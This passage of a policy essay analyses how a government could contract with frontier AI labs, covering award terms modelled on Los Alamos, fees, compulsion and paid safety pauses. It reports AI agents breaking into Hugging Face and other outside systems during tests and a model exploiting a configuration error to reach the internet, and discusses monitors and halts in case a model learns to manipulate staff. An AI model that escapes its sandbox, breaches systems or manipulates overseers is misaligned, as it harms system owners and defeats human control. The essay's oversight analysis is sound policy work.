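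In Levin's model, the two sides can also pay each other, so cooperation depends on whether the relationship is worth more to them jointly than what they could gain in total by cheating. A government agency has less freedom to make such payments. Levin also finds that when one side judges the other's work subjectively, the best contract ends after poor performance. A buyer that only withholds a bonus saves money, so it is tempted to rate the work unfairly low. Ending the relationship also hurts the buyer, so the buyer has less reason to lie.

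Baker, Gibbons and Murphy add that ownership affects which party is tempted to break the agreement. A lab that owns the model can sell access to someone else after a dispute, while a government that owns it can take the model and refuse the promised extension.

Field evidence broadly supports the theory. *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting* (Gil and Marion, 2013) studied bidding for highway work in California. Contractors that had often worked with their subcontractors bid less, but only where they could expect enough future work. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studied an Italian utility that announced it would consider suppliers' audited records when awarding future contracts. Suppliers then complied better with its quality and safety requirements. The utility's auditors could check those requirements at the work site,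 which is much easier than checking how hard a lab has looked for a hidden flaw.

Edwards reaches a similar view from the weak record of incentive fees. If companies care more about future business than about profit on the current job, as the Logistics Management Institute found, the prospect of more business should motivate them better than incentive fees do. This is plausible, but he offers no data on whether award terms improved contractors' work. He also warns that officials and contractors who get to know each other well may start to overlook poor performance.

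### Award terms at Los Alamos

The company that took over Los Alamos in 2006 had a contract until September 2013 and could extend it to September 2026. The table shows the share of its at-risk fee it earned each year, calculated from NNSA's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), as amended to 2018. The outcomes for 2009 to 2011 and for 2013 are inferred from the contract's changing end date.

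| Fiscal year | At-risk fee earned | Effect on the contract's length |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 81 percent | One year added |
| 2009–2011 | 81–84 percent | One year added each time |
| 2012 | 68 percent | One year added by waiver |
| 2013 | 82 percent | None |
| 2014 | None | No year added, one earned year withdrawn |
| 2015 | 74 percent, before a further cut | None |

Watchdog groups criticized the 2012 waiver, according to Government Executive's *NNSA Defends Contract Extensions but Congressional Scrutiny Expected* (2013). They said the operator needed 80 percent of its at-risk fee to qualify for another year, but NNSA's fee official overruled the local staff and granted the year anyway. She also gave Livermore's operator, which had earned 78 percent, an extra $541,527 to bring it up to 80 percent so that it received another year too. The groups complained partly that she had given no reasons.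 NNSA's spokesman replied that ratings had to reflect all of a contractor's work, and that judging it on one project would be short-sighted.

Congress then required NNSA to report any future waivers to congressional committees, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico. After the 2014 drum accident, NNSA denied the operator another one-year contract extension and revoked one it had already granted.

To earn a one-year extension for its work in 2015, the operator had to be rated better than "satisfactory" in all six areas. It did so in five but scored 49 percent in operations and infrastructure, where it needed 51, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year* (2016). The problems in 2015 included an electrical explosion that badly injured a worker. NNSA decided to let the contract expire in September 2017.

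ExchangeMonitor valued the lost years at $17 billion to $19 billion, nearly all of it money for running the laboratory. The maximum fee, at 3 percent, would have been roughly $510 million to $570 million, and the operator would still have had to earn each of those years. Two points on one official's scale determined whether it kept its chance at that money. Such a sharp threshold gives the contractor a strong reason to argue about its score. The government could soften the threshold by awarding three months for a near miss and a full year for excellent work.

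In 2016, NNSA extended the operator's contract by a year even though the operator hadn't qualified for the extension. The agency was already choosing a new operator for Sandia and would have had trouble running two large competitions at once, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos contract extended for another year*. The extension restored the September 2018 end date that the contract had before the accident.

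According to GAO, NNSA asked for bids in October 2017, evaluated four proposals and chose Triad in June 2018, more than four years after the accident. None of the losing bidders protested. The contract NNSA announced has a five-year base and five one-year options instead of award terms, so Triad has no contractual right to a sixth year, however well it performs.

### Performance near the end of a contract

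The prospect of an extension can't motivate a contractor that knows it is leaving. In the simplest version of the theory, if neither side will keep its promises in the last year, that year can't reward good behavior in the year before, and so on back to the start. By contrast, in Iossa and Rey's model (*Building Reputation for Contract Renewal*, 2014), a contractor that hopes for renewal works harder as the decision approaches, because the buyer gives most weight to recent performance.

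Los Alamos doesn't clearly support either prediction. NNSA said in the first half of fiscal 2016 that the contract would end, yet the operator earned 85 percent of its at-risk fee that year, its highest share since taking over in 2006. But its partners the University of California and Bechtel competed for the next contract on separate teams, according to Exchange Monitor, so each still had a reputation to protect.

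In the contract's last two years, from October 2016, the fixed share of the maximum fee also rose from 30 to 80 percent, so the operator had less to lose from a low rating. It sent plutonium by air in 2017, one of several "snafus" that ExchangeMonitor lists after the drum accident. But the laboratory had made serious mistakes earlier too, and one site isn't enough to tell whether the contract's approaching end made such mistakes more likely.

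A better test would study contractors that couldn't or wouldn't bid again. A lab that planned to return to purely commercial work would be one. The government would need another way to hold it to its promises in the final year, such as withholding part of the fee until inspectors finished checking its work.

### When the government cannot replace the contractor

An award term deters carelessness only if the contractor believes the government might refuse it. Suppose the lab expects the government to refuse an extension after only a quarter of serious failures. Even if the lab is certain to get the extension otherwise, a serious failure costs it, on average, a quarter of $118 million, or about $29 million.

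Governments often keep contractors because replacing them is difficult. In 2022, NNSA canceled a contract worth up to $28 billion for new managers at two weapons plants, Pantex and Y-12, and extended the existing operator for at least two years (Leone, *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites*, 2022). At Livermore, where the contract was due to expire in 2026, NNSA's *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition LLNL MO Contract Extension* (2024) proposed keeping the same operator until 2032 without competition. This extension may have been sensible, since Livermore had improved its record and met the award-term criteria listed in NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, DE-AC52-07NA27344, Fiscal Year 2015 Performance Fee* (2015). But contractors have less reason to worry about the criteria if they see extensions granted outside the award-term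 process.

Waivers can affect other companies too. After the 2012 exceptions, GAO's Allison Bawden asked whether future bidders would take contract structures "as seriously." More recently, GAO found that companies may not bid for laboratory contracts if they expect unfair treatment. Fewer bidders would make the existing operator even harder to replace.

One alternative is to grant the longest possible term at the start and shorten it after poor work. WorldCC's *Is an Award Term approach a good idea* recommends this for contractors that have to make large investments, since they get more time to recover the cost. The drawback for safety is that officials already tend to avoid disputes, and if they do nothing, the contractor stays in place for 20 years, whereas under an award term the contract would end on time.

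### Award terms for frontier labs

With three to six capable labs, the government could give the next training run to a different lab if their models were about equally good, an option NASA lacked when Boeing was its only supplier of a rocket stage.

But changing operators at Los Alamos was easier than replacing a frontier lab would be, because the government owned the site and most of the laboratory's roughly 12,000 employees could stay and work for the new company. A frontier lab owns its computing contracts, software and models, and it employs the people who understand them. A replacement lab would have to start from its own model and might need months to move the work to secure facilities. The incumbent could also become a rival as soon as it lost the contract.

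The government could make its threat more believable by keeping a second lab on a smaller contract, with cleared staff and access to a secure cluster. It could also obtain the right to transfer the model and its training records. These measures would cost money every year, and the second copy of a dangerous model would need protection too. If the extension went to whichever lab had the more capable model, the labs would race each other to win it, so a lab should have to meet minimum safety standards before officials compare capabilities.

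The delay before the extra years begin may be the larger problem. Under NASA's rule, officials are supposed to weigh likely changes in technology before using award terms, and few technologies have changed as fast as AI. A lab may reasonably doubt that the same project, or the same kind of model, will exist in five years. If the project has a 20 percent chance of ending each year, a single extra year that starts one year from now is worth about $26 million today, more than the $22 million value of five extra years that start in five years.

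An AI contract should therefore offer shorter extensions, perhaps six months at a time, decided sooner after the work they reward. But a hidden flaw in a model may not appear until after the decision. The Los Alamos clause partly addresses this, because a serious failure could take away years the operator had already earned. With six-month extensions, however, a lab would rarely have much earned time left to lose, so the government would still have to rely on money it had held back.

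## Replacing the returns that a lab's investors would give up

In the earlier example, five extra contract years at $50 million each were worth about $118 million to the lab. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each, so that would matter little to their owners. A government that wanted either lab to give up its commercial business entirely would have to replace the profits its investors hope for, and no fixed fee that US law allows would be nearly enough. It would have to replace much less if the lab kept that business.

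### What the two labs are worth

In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early November, it had lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and received the first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19 at $83 each. On December 3, the shares reached $122.18, valuing the company at roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

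The revenue figures below come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Yearly costs are four times the sum of quarterly revenue and operating loss.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.63 trillion |
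| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Yearly costs at that rate | About $84 billion | About $70 billion |

OpenAI's reported loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, so its costs are higher than the loss suggests. Anthropic's valuation excludes employees' options and similar claims. Including them at the same share price would bring it to about $2.2 trillion.

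Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Recurring revenue usually projects a recent month over a full year, so it exceeds actual revenue at a growing company. Even so, $70 billion is hard to reconcile with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

### A fee that matches the market

Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year. On $1.4 trillion, that is $140 billion. If the fee can't exceed 15 percent of estimated cost, the government would have to buy about $930 billion of work a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned roughly $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, as of their first-quarter earnings.

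| Valuation | 10 percent return | Yearly cost at which a 15 percent fee would equal it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September target, $1.4 trillion | $140 billion | $933 billion |
| OpenAI in November, $1.25 trillion | $125 billion | $833 billion |
| Anthropic on December 3, $1.63 trillion | $163 billion | $1,087 billion |

If the government instead paid for everything OpenAI does now, a 15 percent fee on $84 billion would be $12.5 billion, or 1 percent of the company's valuation. At Anthropic, the same calculation gives $10.5 billion, or 0.6 percent.

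An award fee could lawfully be larger, but a $125 billion fee on $84 billion of work would be about 150 percent of cost, which would be hard for any agency to defend. A government contract is also less risky than an investment in AI, so investors should accept a lower return. At a 5 percent return, OpenAI's owners would still want $62.5 billion a year, five times the maximum fixed fee.

The owners do not receive any of these returns as money today. If OpenAI had all its costs reimbursed and received a $12.5 billion fee, it would go from losing about $44 billion a year to making a profit. Its investors would be giving up a chance of much larger profits later, and nobody knows what that chance is worth. A fee based on the share price would be unworkable because the price can change so much in a few days. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on November 25, eight days before their record, and over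 those eight days a 10 percent return on the company rose from about $98 billion to $163 billion.

### If the lab keeps its commercial business

A lab could stay in business while doing most public work, so the government would have to replace only what the lab loses because of the contract. Suppose a lab with Anthropic's current revenue, about $68 billion a year, takes on $10 billion of government work for one year. Its profit would fall by half of any revenue it loses, because it would have spent the other half on computing to serve customers.

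| Source of loss | Assumption | Lost revenue | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted staff | 300 researchers would each have brought in $6.6 million | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Delay | The next commercial model is two months late, and sales in those months are 15 percent lower | $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Exclusivity | The lab can't sell abilities that would have produced 5 percent of its revenue | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
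| Total | | $7.1 billion | $3.5 billion |

The $6.6 million is Anthropic's revenue per employee over the past year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The other assumptions are invented. The total is about 2 percent of the $163 billion in the previous calculation, but still more than the $1.5 billion maximum fixed fee on a $10 billion contract. The government would have to find the other $2 billion elsewhere or ask for less. Without exclusivity, the loss falls to $1.8 billion. The lab may also learn things from the public work that it can sell, as General Electric did at Knolls, and the government should subtract their value from the loss.

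The loss from delay is the hardest to estimate. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so a late model could hurt sales badly. But no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, which suggests that a lab can recover. If investors decided that it couldn't recover and lowered the company's valuation by 5 percent, the owners would lose about $80 billion, more than 20 times the total in the table.

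No sensible contract would insure a lab against that risk. The government could reduce it by placing the same restrictions on the lab's rivals, since much of the harm from a delay comes from rivals moving ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other labs do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

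Exclusivity can also become more expensive than expected because AI prices fall quickly. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of a given amount of AI work at a given quality fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. At that rate, a model that the government kept to itself for a year could then sell for only about a sixth of its original price.

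### Payments beyond the ordinary fee

The government could make up the difference in several ways, and they affect the lab's behavior differently:

| Payment | Who bears the risk | Does it reward speed or caution? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of shares | The government shares in later gains and losses | Speed, if investors value a faster lab more highly |
| One-time compensation | The government if it overestimates the loss, the lab if it underestimates | Neither, unless payment depends on delivery |
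| Guaranteed purchases | The lab bears development costs, and the government may buy more than it needs | Speed if purchases start at delivery, caution if they depend on safety and continue through delays |
| Royalties on later commercial use | The lab | Speed and wide release |
| Capped returns | Investors bear the losses and give up the largest gains | Less gambling, but still speed below the cap |

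A 10 percent stake in OpenAI would cost the government $125 billion at November's valuation. If the company issued new shares, it could spend that money on the work. If the government bought existing shares, the money would go to the investors who sold them. The Trump administration set a precedent in 2025 by taking a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that President Trump, Senator Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive all favored some public stake in AI companies.

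An equity stake gives the government a financial reason to want the lab to move fast. If it owned 10 percent of Anthropic and ordered a halt that lowered the company's value by 5 percent, its own holding would lose about $8 billion. The shares also wouldn't give the government control, because Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and a trust elects four of its seven directors. The government would therefore still need to put safety terms in the contract.

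*One-time compensation.* A single fixed payment doesn't depend on what the lab does later, so the payment itself creates no pressure to hurry or skip tests. It works best as compensation for exclusivity, because both sides can define what the lab may not sell and for how long. It works less well for delay, because a lab paid for an expected two-month delay profits if the delay lasts only one month.

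*Guaranteed purchases.* The government could promise to buy a minimum amount of AI services each year. If half the revenue were profit, $7 billion of purchases would replace the $3.5 billion in the example. The government would at least get services it could use.

A steady income may matter more to the labs than its size suggests, because their bills are largely fixed. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That year's bill is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Hürriyet Daily News reports that at least $417 billion of chip and server rental is due however the business performs. A lab with these bills can't easily wait several months for a customer to approve its model.

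*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington security think tank CNAS, predicts that governments and businesses will demand more safety than consumers will. It recommends that governments use their purchases to show labs that safe and secure products will sell. A purchase guarantee can do this if the models have to meet safety conditions first. But a guarantee that begins only when the lab delivers a model puts the same pressure on the lab as a milestone does.

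If the government owned the finished model, it could pay the lab royalties, a share of what other users paid for the model. This would cost the government little at the start. But a model that is too dangerous to release earns no royalties, so the lab would lose all this income by reporting the danger. Falling prices add to the pressure to release early, because a delay would reduce the royalties. A minimum payment that doesn't depend on release would help, though it would also make the royalty more like ordinary compensation.

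*Capped returns.* A cap limits what investors can earn and leaves the rest to the public or a charity. It can reduce the returns the government has to replace, though it doesn't pay the lab anything. Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth $300 billion. Its expected value is $1.27 trillion. With a cap at $2 trillion, the expected value to investors falls to $470 billion, and a 10 percent annual return falls from $127 billion to $47 billion.

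The cap also weakens the owners' incentive to cut corners. If doing so raised the chance of success from 10 to 11 percent, it would be worth $97 billion to them without the cap and $17 billion with it. But investors who have already paid for uncapped returns would lose $800 billion of expected value by accepting a cap, and would want compensation for that too, so caps are much easier to set before anyone invests. OpenAI once limited the profits it could distribute, but it removed those limits in its 2025 restructuring, as Eldar and Ørberg recount in Bloomberg Government.

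### What directors may accept

The law gives a lab's directors considerable discretion to take poorly paid public work, even if shareholders sue them for it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. Eldar and Ørberg add that courts generally defer to a board's judgment. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so its board could defend a safety contract that pays less than commercial work, though the law doesn't require it to sign one.

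Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Someone who bought shares after reading that would find it hard to complain about the measures later. On the day the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as safety required before training and releasing models, and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is public and Amodei has a lot of votes, but the government couldn't enforce the promise as it could a contract term.

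The prospectus also gives the board reasons to refuse a contract that restricts the use of AI to improve AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan depends on this work, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it.

Control by a trust or nonprofit doesn't remove the financial interest either. Mint reports that Anthropic issued about 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary that it wholly owns. They were worth about $103 billion at the December price, and the board can add to the holding each time the price rises by 50 percent. OpenAI's foundation plans to pay for its charitable work, starting with a $25 billion commitment, out of income from the company. A long delay would therefore reduce the money for good causes, so even a public-spirited director would have a reason to avoid one. According to Eldar and Ørberg, there are few clear rules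 for how OpenAI's foundation should balance safety against income.

Anthropic's trust also has limited power. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. A government negotiating with the lab would have to persuade these people, many of whom own shares.

### What compulsion would cost

If the owners refused, the government could try to force a contract on them under the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Act also gives the government power over the distribution of materials and services. The government might use this power to take most of the available computing capacity, which would effectively ban frontier training outside its own project without formally nationalizing any lab. Whether the Act allows this is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

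The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Courts usually set this at the property's market value and are less willing to compensate owners for lost opportunities. What the government owed would therefore depend on what it took. A lab forced to accept a contract would receive the contract price, and its owners would have to argue that their commercial losses were also a taking. If the government took over a lab's computing clusters for a year, it would probably owe about a year's rent. If it took the shares themselves, it would owe their market value.

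Half of Anthropic would have cost about $490 billion at the low on November 25 and about $815 billion on December 3. The threat of a seizure would lower the price, so a court might have to estimate what the shares would have been worth without the threat.

*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI companies* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Senator Sanders's bill would take half of the stock of the largest AI companies without paying for it. The bill would do this through a one-time 50 percent tax, creating a public fund of nearly $7 trillion. Sanders argues that AI was built from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, responded to an earlier version of the plan. He considers it confiscation and argues that taking half of a business is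 no more lawful than taking all of it. A genuine tax doesn't require compensation, however, so the plan's legality could depend largely on whether the courts accepted it as a tax.

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) goes further and calls for nationalizing the AI companies. Ackerman compares their technology to a weapon of mass destruction, thinks the owners should receive nothing, and would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. He wrote partly to correct readers who thought he wanted a bailout, including one who had told him about the huge sums France paid for its nationalizations in the 1980s. But the Act's power to compel contracts does not obviously extend to taking ownership, and the Fifth Amendment would apply either way. His argument from sovereignty is political and gives a court little reason to set the amendment aside.

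### Whether the owners deserve to be paid

Generous payment makes practical sense because the government needs the lab's cooperation more than its shares. Researchers can resign, and a seized lab would be worth much less without them. The threat of confiscation could also harm safety. If a dangerous discovery strengthens the case for seizing the company, its managers have a reason to avoid looking for one or to hide any they find. They have less reason to do either if the owners expect fair payment.

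One argument against replacing the whole return is that a lab's market price includes profits from risks that other people bear. Suppose a lab worth $1.25 trillion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage that it would never have to pay for. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, compared with the $125 billion annual return its investors want. A government that replaced the whole return would mostly be paying them for the freedom to endanger the public. It would also show other companies that they can get bought out by building something dangerous.

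CNAS would make companies bear more of this cost through clearer liability laws and insurance. Such laws would probably lower the labs' valuations and therefore the price of any later purchase or taking. They are also easier to pass before the government becomes a major shareholder or depends on one supplier. CNAS warns that the government could lose some of its power over a company that becomes too big to fail. A lab with a trillion-dollar valuation and hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed bills may already be close to that point.

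A government can partly satisfy both sides by separating what it asks of one lab from what it requires of every lab. It should pay for the researchers, computing and exclusive rights it wants for its own project. It usually owes nothing when a general safety law makes a business less profitable. In the worked example, exclusivity accounted for $1.7 billion of the lab's $3.5 billion loss. If the law barred every company from selling those abilities, the contract would no longer cause that $1.7 billion loss, and the government would need to replace only the remaining $1.8 billion.

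## Writing a contract that pays a lab to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work for safety reasons in 2026. They decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart, and they bore the cost of the delays. If a government wants a lab it hires to do the same, the contract has to cover what work stops, when it restarts, and who pays for the delay.

### The pauses of 2026

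In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it found that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House that the release would be late, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

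Anthropic paused work after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an earlier freeze, in April, when the company stopped all changes to its RL tasks. It found faults in more than 10 percent of those tasks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because its researchers raised safety concerns. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model.

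| Period | Company | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to RL tasks | About a month |
| July–August | OpenAI | RL on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Several weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks and outside cyber tests | Several weeks for the RL tasks |
| September 20–October 1 | OpenAI | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
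| From September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| November–January | Anthropic | *Pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage of training | At least six weeks |

All of these pauses were partial. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its November delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models that month.

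Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but the company withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay shows that it may still choose to pause in a close race. But a government that relied on the lab's own policy would have the weakest assurance of a pause when the race was closest.

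### What the pauses cost

Public information about the cost is vague. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covered. Amodei also wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

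Staff time is easier to picture. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. During the November delay, it moved dozens more engineers to safety work and began moving about 100 others, UA.News reports.

The lost lead may matter more than the bills. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is unclear whether investors agreed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause.

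The same post points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November start date. If a government contract pays for each month of delay and only the lab knows the original schedule, the lab can collect payment for a delay it had already planned. The contract therefore needs a dated training schedule from the start.

### The same pause under each contract

Suppose a lab has a two-year contract to develop a frontier model. The expected cost is $12 billion and the expected fee is $1.2 billion, or $50 million a month. Halfway through, the model reaches a capability threshold and the lab pauses for six months. Salaries, reserved computing and safety work cost $400 million a month during the pause, or $2.4 billion in total. The lab must still do all the remaining training afterward, so the $2.4 billion is an added cost.

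The incentive-fee contract has an 80/20 share ratio and deducts $50 million for each month of delay. The lab was on target before the pause.

| Contract | What the pause costs the lab | What it costs the government |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal fee | Nothing | $2.4 billion |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | No fee, but six months | $2.4 billion |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee, no minimum | $780 million | $1.62 billion |
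| Cost-plus-incentive-fee, $600 million minimum | $600 million | $1.8 billion |
| Fixed-price milestone | $2.4 billion, plus interest | Nothing |
| Cost-plus-award-fee | Zero to $300 million | $2.1–2.4 billion |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee with standby payment | Nothing | $2.7 billion |

*Nominal fee.* A lab working for one dollar still loses six months in which its staff could have done something more profitable.

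Under a fixed fee, the lab collects the same $1.2 billion over 30 months instead of 24, so its average monthly fee falls from $50 million to $40 million. A lab that has to deliver a finished model to collect the whole fee also risks losing the unpaid half if work never restarts.

Under an incentive fee, the lab loses $480 million (20 percent of $2.4 billion), plus $300 million for the delay. A $600 million minimum on the whole fee limits the total loss to $600 million. If the minimum applies only to the part of the fee that depends on cost, the lab loses the full $780 million, because the $480 million loss doesn't bring that part down to the minimum.

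Under a fixed-price contract, the lab's expected profit of $1.2 billion becomes a loss of the same size. The lab also waits six months longer for its next milestone payment. If that payment is $2.64 billion, one fifth of the price, the wait costs about $130 million in interest at 10 percent a year. Few companies would report a threshold on these terms if they could avoid it.

Under an award-fee contract, the pause fills one six-month evaluation period, with $300 million at stake. Officials can pay all of it if they admire the lab's caution, or none if they wanted the model by spring. Officials have mostly paid in the past, but the lab has to decide whether to pause before it knows how much it will receive.

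Under a standby payment, the government reimburses the lab's costs while it pauses and pays an extra $50 million a month, the fee the lab would have earned by working. The lab later collects the rest of its ordinary fee. The combined fee of $1.5 billion is 12.5 percent of the original estimated cost, so it would fit under the 15 percent limit on fixed fees for research.

The extra $300 million makes the lab much more willing to pause than the fixed fee would, if the lab would otherwise have hesitated because of the lost time. None of these figures includes commercial losses, which for a large lab could exceed the whole fee.

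### Defining and declaring the threshold

The contract should attach a fixed list of capabilities, tests and scoring rules, which the lab cannot change by revising its own policy. An expert body outside the project should approve the list, because both the lab and the project's officials want the model finished.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how much judgment a threshold can involve. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Evaluators could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened". OpenAI said on August 7 that Astra might have reached this level, and confirmed it on September 1.

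A lab might do a lot of training in those three and a half weeks, so the contract should set a lower warning level that triggers more testing and limits on the model's access. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise recommends a substantial gap between the abilities a team must report and those that require a halt.

Either the lab or the government's evaluators should be able to declare that a model has reached the threshold, because a lab acting in good faith may still miss a danger. After break-ins by its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Evaluators need to test intermediate versions of the model themselves, and suspicion that it has crossed the threshold should be enough for a short halt.

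Hastings-Woodhouse would let even a junior member of the technical staff stop a training run. One designated senior person would carry out the order and have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff would justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the project's board within several more hours. Under a narrower OpenAI rule, staff are supposed to pause an activity if the company's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

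### What stops

The halt should cover further training that could increase the dangerous ability, any use of the model with tools or internet access, and any use of it to build its successor. Security work and safety testing should continue, but only in an environment the evaluators have approved, since testing a dangerous model can cause an accident. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume, and prioritized moving safety research into its more secure systems.

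Labs can disguise capability research as safety research. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, but it exempts safety and security work. Techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. In a government contract, the evaluators should approve the list of work permitted during a pause and be able to inspect the computing logs.

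The US government usually halts a contract with a *stop-work order*. NASA issued four between February and April 2026, for the rocket upper stage, payload adapter, launch tower and HALO module. It issued them because it had changed its plans for the Moon, according to its Office of Inspector General, and the orders had little to do with safety.

In its traditional form, the standard federal stop-work clause lets the contracting officer stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. The contractor must keep its costs down during the stoppage. The officer then either cancels the stop-work order or terminates the work. If work resumes, the contractor can ask for more time and money.

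This clause is poorly suited to a pause triggered by a capability threshold. A six-month pause is twice as long as the officer can order alone. Keeping costs down could mean sending home the people who should be studying the model. The contractor also has to negotiate its compensation afterward, so it can't know in advance how much reporting a danger will cost it. An AI contract needs a separate safety-halt clause that sets the payment beforehand and lets the lab pause without waiting for an order.

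(A stop-work order is also different from *stop-work authority*, a common safety rule in construction and manufacturing that lets workers refuse a dangerous task without punishment. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the related court decisions protect the individual worker's refusal, and would not give one worker the right to halt a whole project.)

### What the government still pays

During the halt, the government should reimburse approved costs, pay the standby fee and extend every deadline by one day for each day lost. It has to set aside the money in advance ($2.7 billion in the example) because the pause could otherwise push the project past its cost ceiling.

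The lab should not bill the government for computing that it uses for its own customers. If $250 million of the monthly $400 million is for computing, and the lab moves 40 percent of the computing to commercial work, the bill should fall by $100 million a month.

Part of the standby fee could depend on delivering safety evidence, as long as the amount is the same whatever the evidence shows. Suppose $120 million of the $300 million is for a thorough investigation of the model. If the government paid only for a reassuring result, a careful investigation with a 50 percent chance of producing one would earn the lab $60 million on average, while a shallow investigation with an 80 percent chance would earn it $96 million. Paying the $120 million whatever the result removes this $36 million incentive to do a shallow investigation. Evaluators still have to repeat some tests to check that the investigation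 was thorough.

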